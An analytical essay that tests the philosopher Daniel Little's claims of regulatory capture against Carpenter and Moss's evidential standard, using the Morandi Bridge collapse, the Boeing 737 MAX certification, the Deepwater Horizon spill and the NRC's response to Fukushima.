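# Daniel Little on regulatory capture and the independence of safety regulators

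## What Little means by regulatory capture and how capture can be shown

Political scientists and economists use the term "regulatory capture" when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to police. Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein developed the idea in the 1950s in their work on American regulatory commissions. The economist George Stigler gave it its best-known form in 1971, in which an industry acquires regulation and uses it to keep competitors out. People who complain of capture today usually mean something closer to the reverse, that an agency has been too lenient with a dangerous business and an accident has followed.

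Daniel Little, a philosopher of social science, approaches regulatory capture through the study of disasters. He has written about the organisational causes of accidents for more than a decade on his blog, Understanding Society. In *Sources of technology failure* (2023), he sorts those causes into organisational dysfunctions, behavioural shortcomings, system failures and regulatory dysfunctions, and adds that a major disaster often involves most or all of them. He also includes capture in the blog's wider list of the ways organisations go wrong, describing it as the capture of decision-making by powerful outsiders. On his view, then, an agency can fail badly without being captured.

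Little's working definition of regulatory capture is a situation in which the private owners of a risky enterprise "use their economic power to influence or intimidate" the agencies that nominally oversee them. He gives it in Understanding Society's *The Morandi Bridge collapse and regulatory capture*, a post on the Genoa motorway bridge that fell in August 2018. Understanding Society's *Regulatory failure in freight rail traffic* (2023), a later post on American railways, similarly describes industries capturing agencies by using their financial and political resources.

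The word "intimidate" means that capture does not require a bribe. A regulator may be frightened or outmatched. Little thinks regulators are normally outmatched, and in the Understanding Society post on the bridge he writes of a power imbalance that "almost always exists" between large corporations and the agencies that oversee them. If he is right, the conditions for capture exist nearly everywhere, and we need to explain why some regulators resist it. But he defines capture by what the owners do, and does not say how far a regulator's decisions must move to count as capture or how anyone would establish that the owners moved them.

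### Where the power comes from

Little takes much of his account of business influence from the political scientist Pepper Culpepper. Culpepper's book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* compares the rules on corporate control, especially hostile takeovers, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* reports that managers of large firms got the rules they favoured in all four countries, often against substantial political opposition. Differences between governing parties did not explain the outcomes.

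Culpepper's explanation is salience, meaning how much an issue matters to the average voter compared with other political issues. Takeover law matters to hardly any voters, so politicians gain little by fighting over it, and only people with a direct stake stay involved. Managers do well under these conditions. They have strong lobbyists, and legislators and reporters defer to them because they know how companies work and few other people do. They also sit on the committees that draft the rules, where they can define the question before anyone else proposes an answer.

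The Dutch Peters Committee of 1997 shows how this works. It was to draft a voluntary code of best practice in corporate governance. A former chief executive chaired it, and its members included representatives of the association of Dutch companies that issue securities, the pension funds and the Amsterdam Stock Exchange, but not the unions. Dutch companies essentially ignored its forty recommendations, and scholars of corporate finance treat the episode as a textbook failure of self-regulation. Culpepper thinks they have misread it, because a code that nobody had to follow suited the managers who dominated the committee. They wanted above all to keep their defences against hostile takeovers, and they succeeded.

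The advantage fades once voters begin to care about an issue. Culpepper's examples, in the same Understanding Society post, include the pay of top executives and the conflicts of interest at accounting firms that the Enron scandal exposed. When such an issue attracts public attention, politicians have reason to take it up and business journalists have reason to learn the technical details.

Little applies the argument to safety in Understanding Society's *Why do regulatory organizations fail?*. He writes that only a few issues become salient, and that they stay so for a limited time and often in one place. People on Long Island fought hard against the Shoreham nuclear plant, while the public in Chicago and Dallas did not mobilise. The companies, however, remain interested in their profits throughout. An obvious difficulty is that Culpepper studied takeovers, whereas a fatal accident is about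 as salient as a regulatory issue can get. The argument seems to deserve most weight for the years before an accident, when almost nobody outside the industry is interested in inspection schedules and staffing levels.

Little also draws on Charles Perrow, a sociologist best known for his theory of "normal accidents" in high-risk plants. Perrow held that some industrial systems are both complex, so that small faults combine in ways operators cannot foresee, and tightly coupled, so that there is no slack to stop one fault from setting off the next. On Little's reading, Perrow does not explain the failures of regulators in this way. An agency is neither complex nor tightly coupled in the way a petroleum plant is, and the Understanding Society post even raises the possibility that a regulator might perform better with tighter links among its scientists, inspectors and commissioners.

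Perrow instead explains regulatory failure through interests, influence and power. An agency fails when it has top administrators whose careers and dependencies pull them away from safety, or when owners and other powerful outsiders can shape its rules and how its staff carry them out. Political pressure may come through the executive or through lobbying of the legislature. Commissioners may simply sympathise with the business needs of the firms they regulate.

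Not all of Perrow's cases fit this pattern. He criticizes FEMA, the US federal disaster agency, for its response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but most of the faults he lists are ordinary ones like poor planning, incompetent executives, and weak coordination. Little remarks that they could as easily have occurred at the headquarters of a parcel company. This matters for Perrow's broader claim, which Little quotes in the Understanding Society post on freight rail, that almost every major industrial accident in recent times involved either regulatory failure or deregulation that business had demanded. Even if that is true, we can't infer much from it about how often the regulatory failure was capture.

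### Carpenter and Moss's test

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian of economic policy David Moss argue against treating capture as the explanation for almost any regulatory problem. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, they noticed dozens, perhaps hundreds, of claims that banks had captured their regulators, with very little solid evidence behind them. Their book offers a standard for judging Little's cases, though his own argument rests on Perrow and Culpepper.

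On their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. It may do this in the text of the law or in its application. Anyone who alleges capture ought therefore to supply:

- a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning one that other people can dispute and show to be wrong;
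- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Most allegations of capture do not address the last item. Showing that firms benefit from a rule is not enough, since they might benefit through a mistake, through bureaucratic drift, or because a rule that serves the public happens to suit them too. Showing motive is not enough either. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a letter that scholars have quoted for generations. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because such a commission would grow more and more inclined to take the "business and railroad view of things". The letter shows that one interested observer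 predicted capture, but it is not evidence that the commission then behaved as he predicted.

They accept that such a strict test will miss some real cases, because they think false alarms are far more common. In their judgement, the American agency that comes closest to meeting all three requirements is the defunct Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business, but even there they find the industry's part hard to prove. Philip Wallach, in his review *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, calls the definition exceptionally demanding, mainly because it is so hard to say what the public interest is. He also points out that some of the book's contributors ignore the definition. Susan Webb Yackee, for instance, infers capture at the Department of Transportation from sustained and consistent industry influence over its rules, without saying which public interest the department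 had abandoned. Her data cannot distinguish capture from business winning an argument on the merits. It is easy to leave the public interest unstated when writing about a disaster, because it can seem obvious.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the good that a regulation does, but the public is still better off with it than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or replacing both the policy and the agency. In the closing chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter express the distinction in algebra. Let B stand for the benefits of a regulation, K for its costs, C for the loss that capture causes, and η for the smallest net benefit that would make the regulation worth having. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if B − K ≥ η. Capture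 is strong if it makes such a regulation no longer worth having, so that B − K − C < η. For example, if a hypothetical rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 60, and η is zero, it can lose up to 40 to capture and still be worth keeping.

Oddly, capture would count as weak under this definition even if officials acted wholly in the service of the industry, provided the public still got enough out of the arrangement. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare. That seems plausible for safety regulators, because even a badly compromised aviation inspectorate is probably better than none. Most of the capture Little describes would then be weak in their sense, though it could still cause many deaths.

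Almost all of it would also be what Moss and Carpenter call corrosive capture, in which organised firms weaken rules or their enforcement, making regulation less robust than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend. These firms want less regulation because it costs them money, whereas Stigler's firms wanted more of it as a barrier to rivals. Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is now probably the more common kind. The operator of a motorway bridge, for example, would be unlikely to lobby for stricter inspections to keep competitors out.

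Both kinds can come about without threats or favours. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), a chapter in the same book, the law professor James Kwak describes how regulators can come to share an industry's outlook while sincerely trying to serve the public. He names three routes. Regulators lean towards the views of people they see as part of their own group (identity), people who are richer, more eminent or seem cleverer (status), and people in their social circle (relationships). All three would operate at once if a regulator met a bank's lawyer who had gone to the same law school, earned several times as much and had children at the same school.

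Laboratory experiments provide some of the support for this. People sorted into arbitrary groups give more money to members of their own group. In one bargaining game, players made better offers to those labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the researchers had in effect assigned the labels at random. Kwak adds evidence from finance. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so regulators and lobbyists were often the same people at different points in their careers. In 2010, when staff setting up the new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution, an executive mistook an official from the existing bank regulator for one of the bureau's staff, and the official replied, "No, I'm one of you."

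The account is plausible, but the experiments involve strangers and small stakes, and they cannot show whether cultural capture decided a particular banking rule. Kwak acknowledges that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture determined the outcome, since people always have several reasons for their beliefs. He also accepts that much of what he describes may not meet the book's strict definition of capture. Carpenter and Moss make no exception for cultural capture. They count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harmed the public and firms deliberately set out to produce it.

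Kwak also points out that a bad outcome does not prove a bad policy, because policies only change the odds. A decision should be judged by whether it went against the public interest as people could have known it at the time. An accident is good evidence that something went wrong and a reason to look at the regulator, but it does not by itself satisfy any of Carpenter and Moss's three requirements.

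Little's freight-rail post documents a serious complaint but leaves gaps in the case for regulatory capture. Long trains block the roads of York, Alabama, sometimes for hours, and ambulances cannot get in. One blockage in June 2022 lasted more than ten hours. Drawing on the New York Times, Little reports that the rail companies and their trade association spent $454 million on lobbying over twenty years, and that proposals in Congress failed against the industry's opposition. The public interest is clear if one grants that emergency access outweighs the savings from longer trains, and the industry's action and intent are also documented. A shift in policy is harder to show, because the complaint is that a federal rule was never adopted. Carpenter and Moss could still count that as corrosive capture, because they measure the weakness of regulation against the public interest as well as against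 existing law. But the lobbying that Little documents was directed at Congress, while he describes the problem as the capture of regulatory agencies. He offers no evidence about what the Federal Railroad Administration wanted to do or why it held back.

### The offshore oil regulator

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil ran into the sea. The federal agency in charge of offshore drilling was the Minerals Management Service, which had some 1,600 employees. It leased out the seabed, regulated the drilling and collected the government's revenue from oil and gas. Within about a month the Secretary of the Interior, Ken Salazar, had decided to break up the agency, saying that its missions conflicted.

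The usual explanation for the spill was capture. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives a typical account in *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017), arguing that the industry had long exploited a weak agency. Evidence for capture included investigators' findings of bribery, lavish gifts, drug use and sexual relationships between agency staff and people from the industry. In *Captured by Disaster?* (2014), his chapter on the spill in Carpenter and Moss's book, Christopher Carrigan grants that at first glance this was "perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history". But he objects that most observers then immediately asked why the industry had captured the agency, and gave little thought to how far it had done so or whether capture explained the spill.

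One of his objections is that the worst conduct that came to light before the spill occurred largely in the unit that collected revenue. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports a seminar where he argued this while presenting the research behind the chapter. The revenue unit was centred in Colorado, while the people who regulated drilling worked mainly near the Gulf, especially in Louisiana. The misconduct was not confined to Colorado. Carpenter and Moss cite a May 2010 newspaper report of an official inquiry that found fraternising and drugs at the agency's Louisiana office. Still, gifts to revenue collectors in Colorado are poor evidence about how rigs were inspected.

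Carrigan also doubted that the pursuit of revenue had corrupted safety regulation from within. The two sides of the agency had trouble even sharing production data, and he took this to mean that regulation had, if anything, hindered revenue collection. Congress had spent years criticising the agency's revenue collection while paying little attention to its regulation, and the budget also favoured revenue. But according to The Regulatory Review, Carrigan accepted that the agency's regulatory shortcomings contributed to the disaster, and found that federal agencies that combine regulation with other work perform worse on average.

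His alternative explanation is political: Congress, presidents and the public had all pressed for more energy production, and the agency did what they wanted. Wallach gives the example of its rush to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf that had been off limits, which on Carrigan's account was faithful to the agency's mandate. This matters for Carpenter and Moss's test because they leave open how to measure the public interest, and one measure they mention is what democratic majorities repeatedly choose. It is hard to find a shift away from the public interest by that measure, though one might well find it by a calculation of costs and benefits that gave proper weight to a blowout. On the question of cause, Moss and Carpenter summarise the chapter as showing that special interests did buffet the agency, but that pressure in the same direction came from voters and from legislators who had given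 it potentially incompatible aims.

A defender of the capture story could reply that voters who want cheap oil have not voted for careless inspections, and that Culpepper would expect the industry to get its way on a low-salience matter like inspections. That reply is fair as far as it goes, but in the later *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan describes a long swing in public and political attitudes towards production relative to safe and environmentally responsible drilling, which the spill interrupted only for a while. The trade-off was therefore at least partly visible. One could also argue that the oil companies produced this public mood, but under Carpenter and Moss's rules that claim would need evidence that the companies deliberately tried to shape it and that their effort had an effect.

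The book has a similar result for mine safety. Critics of the US mine safety regulator see a cycle in which the industry dominates it, miners die, and a brief period of strictness follows. Moss and Carpenter report that Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found enforcement also varied with political leadership and the public salience of mine safety, in ways that the industry's influence could not explain. Gordon and Hafer use the term "conditional forbearance" for this pattern, in which the agency is lenient with mine owners when the elected government favours business and becomes stricter when the government changes or an accident shocks the public. Wallach admits that many observers will find the distinction between this and capture too fine to care about, but he thinks it matters. The capture story implies that more pure-hearted regulators could have prevented the accidents, whereas on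 Gordon and Hafer's account the regulators were weighing competing values much as voters had directed through their choice of government.

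## Safety checks left to the company at the Morandi Bridge and at Boeing

Little regards the Morandi Bridge in Genoa and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX as cases of regulatory capture. In both, the regulated company or a firm with the same owner did much of the checking, whereas the American regulators of offshore drilling and mining employed their own inspectors.

### The Genoa bridge

On 14 August 2018 about 200 metres of the Morandi Bridge fell during a rainstorm, killing 43 people. Autostrade per l'Italia operated the bridge under a concession from the Italian state. Atlantia, a holding company controlled by the Benetton family, owned both Autostrade and Spea Engineering, which had inspected the bridge for decades. Little, writing in Understanding Society, takes the details from a New York Times investigation of March 2019. Autostrade was Spea's largest customer, some of Spea's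 offices were inside Autostrade's, and a former Spea engineer called Autostrade's control "absolute". An inspector who found an expensive fault was therefore reporting it to the customer that would have to pay for the repair.

The Ministry of Infrastructure and Transport was supposed to supervise all this, but it was short of money and had only a small fraction of Autostrade's staff. Little concludes that the state gave up its responsibility for public safety when it left inspection to the businesses that profited from the bridge. Carlo Scarpa, an economist, told the Times that the Benettons knew the ministry was weak when they bid, which suggests that they took advantage of the ministry's weakness rather than causing it. The state also had a financial reason to accommodate Autostrade, which paid it nearly €600 million a year in taxes and fees.

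The history of the concession contract offers better evidence of deliberate action by the company. ProMarket, a publication of the Stigler Center at the University of Chicago, summarises a case study of Atlantia by Guy Rolnik, Sara Bagagli and Stefano Feltri. The Benettons bought 30% of Autostrade in 1999 for less than €2.5 billion, and raised their share to 84% over the next five years. Tolls rose faster than inflation every year, and Atlantia paid €11 billion in dividends between 2000 and 2008. After a decade of lobbying, Autostrade had a contract that let it claim up to €20 billion if the state ended the concession early, and only 10% less if the state did so because Autostrade had failed in its obligations. The government kept these terms classified until the bridge collapsed.

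A ministry that might have to pay €18 billion to dismiss a negligent operator cannot credibly threaten to dismiss it, which would weaken even an honest supervisor. But the contract does not show that Autostrade lobbied for weak inspections or wanted the ministry understaffed.

Little also gives an example of intimidation, which he calls an abuse of power. The Benetton family threatened a multimillion-dollar lawsuit, which it never filed, against Marco Ponti, an economist who had served on an expert panel advising the government and had strongly criticized the relationship as one-sided. But Ponti was an adviser, not the regulator, and nothing in Little's account suggests that the threat changed an official decision.

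Engineers appointed by the court in the criminal case later concluded, in 2020, that corroded steel cables inside one of the bridge's concrete stays had given way, and that proper checks and maintenance would very probably have prevented the collapse. In 2023 Gianni Mion, a former head of the Benettons' family holding company, testified that he had asked at a 2010 meeting who certified the bridge's safety. He said Autostrade's general manager, Riccardo Mollo, answered that the company certified it itself.

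On 16 July 2026 the court in Genoa convicted 32 of the 57 defendants. Giovanni Castellucci, Autostrade's former chief executive, received 12 years; prosecutors had requested 18 and a half. Firenze Post's *Sentenza crollo Ponte Morandi* (2026) lists other sentences, including 11 years for Michele Donferri Mitelli, Autostrade's former maintenance chief, eight and a half for Mollo, and five and a half for Antonino Galatà, who had run Spea. Mauro Coletta, the ministry's former head of concession oversight, received five years. The court acquitted 24 people of the charges connected with the collapse, according to Savonanews' *Ponte Morandi, tutti i dettagli della sentenza* (2026). Autostrade and Spea were no longer on trial because they had agreed to pay about €30 million, according to Xinhua's *Former Italian highway company CEO sentenced to 12 years over Morandi bridge* (2026). These are first-instance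 verdicts, and Castellucci's lawyer expects the appeal court to correct what he calls an error.

Coletta's conviction matters most for Little's argument because it extends criminal responsibility from the company to its supervisor. But the convictions over the collapse were for negligence, and an official can neglect a duty because he has too few inspectors, trusts the company, or has been pressured by it. We can't tell which from the sentences alone. We need the court's written reasons, which were due within 90 days unless the court extended the deadline, according to Engineering News-Record's *Italian Court Convicts 32 in Morandi Bridge Collapse Case*.

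The charges also included falsifying official documents, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ex-Italian highway chief jailed for 12 years over Genoa bridge disaster* (2026). In 2019 the authorities had arrested three employees of Atlantia's companies over omissions and false statements in safety reports. Deceiving a regulator is different from capturing it, but a ministry that has to rely on the company's inspections is very easy to deceive.

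The dispute between Atlantia and the government ended when Atlantia sold its controlling stake in Autostrade (Parodi, 2026, *Verdicts awaited in trial over Italy's Genoa bridge collapse*). A consortium led by the state lender Cassa Depositi e Prestiti completed the purchase in 2022. The government also set up ANSFISA, a national safety agency for railways, roads and motorways. The agency addresses the lack of independent inspection, but the state still has a financial interest in the company it supervises, because its own lender controls Autostrade.

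### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new airliner before it can carry passengers, but it leaves most of the checking to the manufacturer, a practice called regulatory delegation. The manufacturer proposes a plan for showing that the aircraft meets each safety requirement, and the FAA decides which items its own engineers will check and which to delegate. For delegated items, the manufacturer's employees examine the tests and analyses and make the official finding in the FAA's name, while a small FAA office oversees them. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually. Under a system that it introduced in 2005 and extended to Boeing in 2009, the manufacturer selects them and they report to its managers.

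The case for leaving safety checks to the company is a serious one. A typical airliner has about four million parts, and the engineers who understand a new system best usually work for the company that designed it. After the MAX crashes, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all the work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The safety record is also very good. Larcker and Tayan, in *Boeing 737 MAX*, put the rate of fatal accidents in the United States at less than one in 45 million flights. In February 2017 Margaret Gilligan, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, told Congress that relying on the industry's own processes let the agency limit its involvement to areas of higher risk. That is sensible if the FAA knows which parts of an aircraft are risky, but it did not know this with the MAX.

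Boeing designed the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo, which used much less fuel than earlier models. It chose to modify the existing 737 because certifying a modification takes three to five years, while designing, building and certifying a new aircraft takes five to nine. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward, where they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which forced the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing up too steeply. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

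In both crashes, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew lost control. The first crash killed 189 people off Indonesia in late 2018, and the second killed 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019.

Little gave his explanation two months later, in Understanding Society's *The 737 MAX disaster as an organizational failure*, which he described as a preliminary effort based on public sources. Most of his argument is about Boeing, where he thinks managers put cost and speed ahead of engineers' judgement, experts in the middle of the company had too little power, and executives had divided incentives. He also criticises the FAA for deferring to Boeing's claims of expertise, lacking the expertise to detect design failures itself, and having "outsourced" regulation to a company with inordinate political clout.

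These complaints about the FAA have different implications. An agency that does not understand a flight-control system will defer to the manufacturer even if nobody has lobbied it, and the obvious remedy is to hire engineers. Boeing's political clout would be evidence of capture if it had affected how the FAA handled the MAX, but Little does not identify a decision it changed.

The New York Times later found that the FAA never fully analysed MCAS. Boeing played down the system's risks, and when it made the system more aggressive late in development, it did not submit the changes in a safety assessment. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical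 pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need.

Boeing had a strong motive to keep that training short. Larcker and Tayan report that Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines required it to cut the price of each aircraft by $1 million if the FAA demanded simulator training. Delegation probably made the FAA more likely to miss a change that Boeing kept from it, because many of the people in the best position to notice worked for Boeing, although an entirely independent regulator could also have missed it.

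### The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018

In his October 2019 Understanding Society post *Regulatory delegation at the FAA*, Little thought he had found a "smoking gun" in a New York Times investigation by Natalie Kitroeff and David Gelles into how the aviation industry shaped the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018. Boeing and two trade associations lobbied for the changes, and both legislators and lobbyists worked from a report on regulation that Boeing had written. The industry also helped persuade Senator Maria Cantwell, whose state of Washington is home to Boeing's manufacturing hub, to introduce language requiring the FAA to give up control of many parts of certification.

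The Act requires the FAA to hand over responsibility for almost every aspect of a new aircraft at the start of development. The agency can take it back only if a full investigation or inspection justifies doing so. The Act also created an industry-centred group to oversee the agency's performance and make recommendations about its employees' pay. Doug Anderson, a former lawyer at the FAA, told the Times that the Act "mandated regulatory capture". Little considers the episode a clear example of Culpepper's quiet politics.

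None of this can explain the crashes, because the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017 and the Act became law in October 2018, only weeks before the first aircraft went down. Little acknowledges that the FAA certified the MAX under the old rules, but he objects that the new ones left the agency with even less oversight. The Act is good evidence of what the industry wanted from Congress and was able to get, but it hardly explains why the FAA failed to examine MCAS.

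The law-firm blog Aviation Airport Development Law traces the problem to an earlier law that fits the dates better. Section 312 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 told the FAA to assess its certification process and recommend ways to streamline it. Boeing and GE Aviation sat on the committee that wrote the recommendations. The committee's report is dated May 2012, and Boeing filed its preliminary certification documents for the MAX the following month.

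The blog presents this as an alternative to the agency capture described in the press, because the instruction came from Congress. That doesn't seem to rule out capture, since Carpenter and Moss also count capture through legislation. But establishing that kind of capture would require knowing who lobbied for section 312, and Little provides no evidence on this comparable to the reporting on the 2018 Act. Delegation was also widespread well before 2012. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that people outside the FAA already carried out more than 90% of its certification activities.

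### The revolving door

Little's October post also mentions three people who moved between the FAA and the aviation industry. He finds it hard to imagine such appointees making neutral, objective judgements about public safety. Some of their careers support his case much more than others.

Ali Bahrami ran the FAA office that certified large airliners until 2013, when he joined the Aerospace Industries Association, the industry's main lobbying group. Little doesn't mention that Bahrami returned to the FAA in 2017 as head of aviation safety. That move is arguably more troubling because he held the post when both MAX aircraft crashed, though he was still at the trade association when the FAA certified the plane.

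Stephen Dickson became head of the FAA only in August 2019, so he had no part in the certification either. He was also a former Delta Air Lines executive, and airlines have their own reasons to want manufacturers held to high standards.

Marion Blakey's career has the closest connection to delegation. She led the FAA from 2002 to 2007, and during that time it adopted the system that lets companies select the employees who act on the agency's behalf. She then became chief executive of the Aerospace Industries Association, but this does not show that she favoured the system to get the industry job.

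Quantitative studies of other agencies have produced conflicting results on whether the prospect of an industry job makes officials lenient. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann compared how examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office treated firms that later hired them with how they treated other firms. Examiners granted significantly more patents to their future employers, and much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. The resulting patents also appeared to be of lower quality.

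Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and colleagues (2015) found roughly the opposite in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*. They followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Their measures of tough enforcement included the damages collected and whether the commission named the chief executive as a defendant. On the whole, lawyers with better prospects in private practice enforced the law more aggressively, although those based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

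The results may differ because the two kinds of officials impress future employers in different ways. A trial lawyer can impress a law firm by winning hard cases against its clients, whereas a patent examiner has less to gain by turning down applications from a firm he hopes to join. An FAA engineer who wants to work for a manufacturer seems more like the patent examiner, because the prospective employer is the one asking for approval. This gives some support to Little's suspicion, but neither study is about safety. Both also concern officials who leave for the private sector, so they offer little evidence about someone like Dickson, who came from it.

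### Delegation since the crashes

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. Manufacturers must now disclose information about safety-critical systems, and the FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf. The Act also forbids companies to interfere with those employees' work, and it restricts the delegation of critical design features until the FAA has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. The disclosure rules seem especially useful, since much of what went wrong happened because the FAA didn't know about the changes to MCAS.

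Boeing still does a good deal of the FAA's work. In 2019 the FAA took over issuing the final certificate that each new MAX needs before delivery, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. The certificates cover whether each finished aircraft is safe to fly, which is separate from design approval. The FAA also renewed Boeing's broader authorisation to act on its behalf for three years from June 2025.

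### How the cases fare against Carpenter and Moss's test

The public interest required somebody independent of the owner to inspect the Genoa bridge. Instead, Atlantia was in charge of checking its own asset, which saved the state from having to build up an inspectorate. There is no proof that the company brought this about. Its lobbying over the contract is well documented, and the contract made the ministry's position worse, but the ministry may have left inspection to Spea simply because it had always lacked the staff to do anything else. A court could find every defendant negligent without settling whether the company's influence led to the arrangement.

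The 2018 Act comes much closer to satisfying the whole test. The industry lobbied for specific language and got it, and the result was a weaker regulator. It is unclear how much difference the lobbying made, because members of both parties already wanted less regulation for the sake of businesses in their states. It is also debatable whether people could have judged before the crashes that more delegation was against the public interest, given how safe flying had become.

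The certification of the MAX itself is a weaker example of capture. Boeing plainly acted in its own interest, and the public suffered for it. But its best-documented act was misleading the FAA about one system on one aircraft, and Carpenter and Moss require a repeated pattern. Showing capture would require evidence that Boeing or its trade associations had pushed the FAA into the general habit of deference that let the deception succeed.

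## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the nuclear industry

Among his cases, Little comes closest to alleging a repeated pattern of decisions in the industry's favour in his discussion of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress created the NRC in 1974 to separate the regulation of civilian nuclear power from its promotion. Five commissioners vote on rules and licences, and a large technical staff advises them. In a 2019 post, *Testing the NRC*, Little examines the agency's oversight of the country's 98 reactors and concludes that it is not in a position to do its main job.

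Little found no full-length study of the NRC as a regulator, so he relies mostly on *Fukushima: The Story of a Nuclear Disaster*, which David Lochbaum, Edwin Lyman and Susan Stranahan wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists. Lochbaum and Lyman know the subject very well, but they are among the NRC's most persistent critics. They think fairly highly of the agency's staff but consider the commissioners unwilling to impose costly rules that the industry opposes. Little draws on their book and on Perrow to identify four factors that weaken nuclear regulation: the industry's political power, pressure to produce energy, control by Congress, and complacency among nuclear professionals.

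### Industry power and the response to Fukushima

Most of Little's American evidence of industry power concerns the NRC's response to the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, when a tsunami caused three reactors to melt down. Engineers design a nuclear plant to withstand a specified set of accidents, called its design basis, which might include a flood up to a certain height. The tsunami exceeded Fukushima's design basis. That July an NRC task force made twelve recommendations, and the first was to set up a clear framework for regulating accidents beyond the design basis. Its members thought the other recommendations would then be straightforward to carry out. Without the framework, they expected case-by-case arguments over equipment, maintenance and training.

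A majority of the commissioners told the staff to postpone the first recommendation and work on the rest. In January 2014 the NRC staff (2014) proposed three smaller changes instead, including a new category of "design-basis extension" events, and predicted only "modest safety enhancements" from them. Lyman (2014) warned the commissioners that this approach might only add more patches. The commissioners never created the category. In January 2019 they made the requirement for portable emergency equipment permanent, but voted three to two to drop a staff proposal requiring plants to prepare for newly calculated flood and earthquake hazards.

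Thirty-one American reactors had containments similar to those at Fukushima. A containment is the structure that holds in radioactive material, and in a severe accident the operators may have to vent gas to keep it from bursting. The gas carries radioactive material with it. In November 2012 the NRC's staff recommended requiring filters on the vents. Lochbaum and his co-authors price the filters at $15 million each. The industry campaigned against the requirement, arguing that plants could reduce releases more effectively with portable equipment. In March 2013 the commissioners voted 3–2 to put off the decision, according to National Geographic's *U.S. Nuclear Regulators Defer Decision on Vent Filters* (2013).

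Little describes this as a vote against requiring filters, which is not quite right. The NRC announced at the time that the vents would have to work under severe accident conditions, and it gave the staff until March 2017 to produce a final rule on filtering. Macfarlane (2013), who chaired the commission, told members of Congress that the staff would consider both filters and a way of using existing systems to reduce radioactive releases by a similar amount. The NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had endorsed that alternative, so the majority had some technical support for hesitating. Macfarlane voted for filters and, according to a New York Times report summarised by the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ, 2013), said that travelling through deserted villages near Fukushima had influenced her.

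Lochbaum and his co-authors think a filter is obviously worth $15 million if it reduces the chance of contamination costing tens of billions, but that depends on how likely the contamination is. If a release would cost $30 billion and a filter would prevent all of it, the filter would be worth buying only for a reactor with at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of such a release over its remaining life. The staff had conceded from the start that the costs exceeded the benefits they could quantify, and recommended filters anyway because the estimates were so uncertain.

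By June 2015 the staff had changed their minds. Satorius (2015), in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*, told the commissioners that a more detailed analysis had found core damage from a long power failure to be less likely than the staff had thought. Pumping in water from outside would also protect the containment in many accidents. Even without filters, the risk of fatal cancer to people living nearby was less than a tenth of the NRC's safety goal. That August the commissioners voted 3–1 against even seeking public comment on the filter question, according to Senator Markey's office (2015), which condemned the decision.

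This fits poorly with Little's account, in which commissioners are to blame for overriding good advice from their staff. It doesn't refute him, because the reasons the staff gave for reassessing the case included recent commission decisions, such as one on how to treat factors that can't be quantified. But he would need to show that the industry had influenced the analysis, or the commission's instructions about it, and he doesn't.

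The staff also found that filters would reduce the area left uninhabitable, and that most countries were requiring them for most of their plants. But the NRC's safety goals measure the risk of death to individuals, so an abandoned town hardly counts if everyone escaped. A regulator could therefore honestly reject filters under those goals, even though a different and equally reasonable view of the public interest could lead it to require them.

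Senator Markey's office (2011) compiled a critical list of commission votes that suggests a broader pattern. In March 2011, for example, the commissioners rejected a staff proposal on security screening at reactor construction sites and relied on a voluntary industry programme instead. That December, four of the five thought it premature to treat all the post-Fukushima upgrades as necessary for "adequate protection", a status that would have exempted them from cost-benefit analysis. The listed votes repeatedly favoured the industry, but Markey's staff picked them to make that point, and a fair test would need to include the votes that went the other way.

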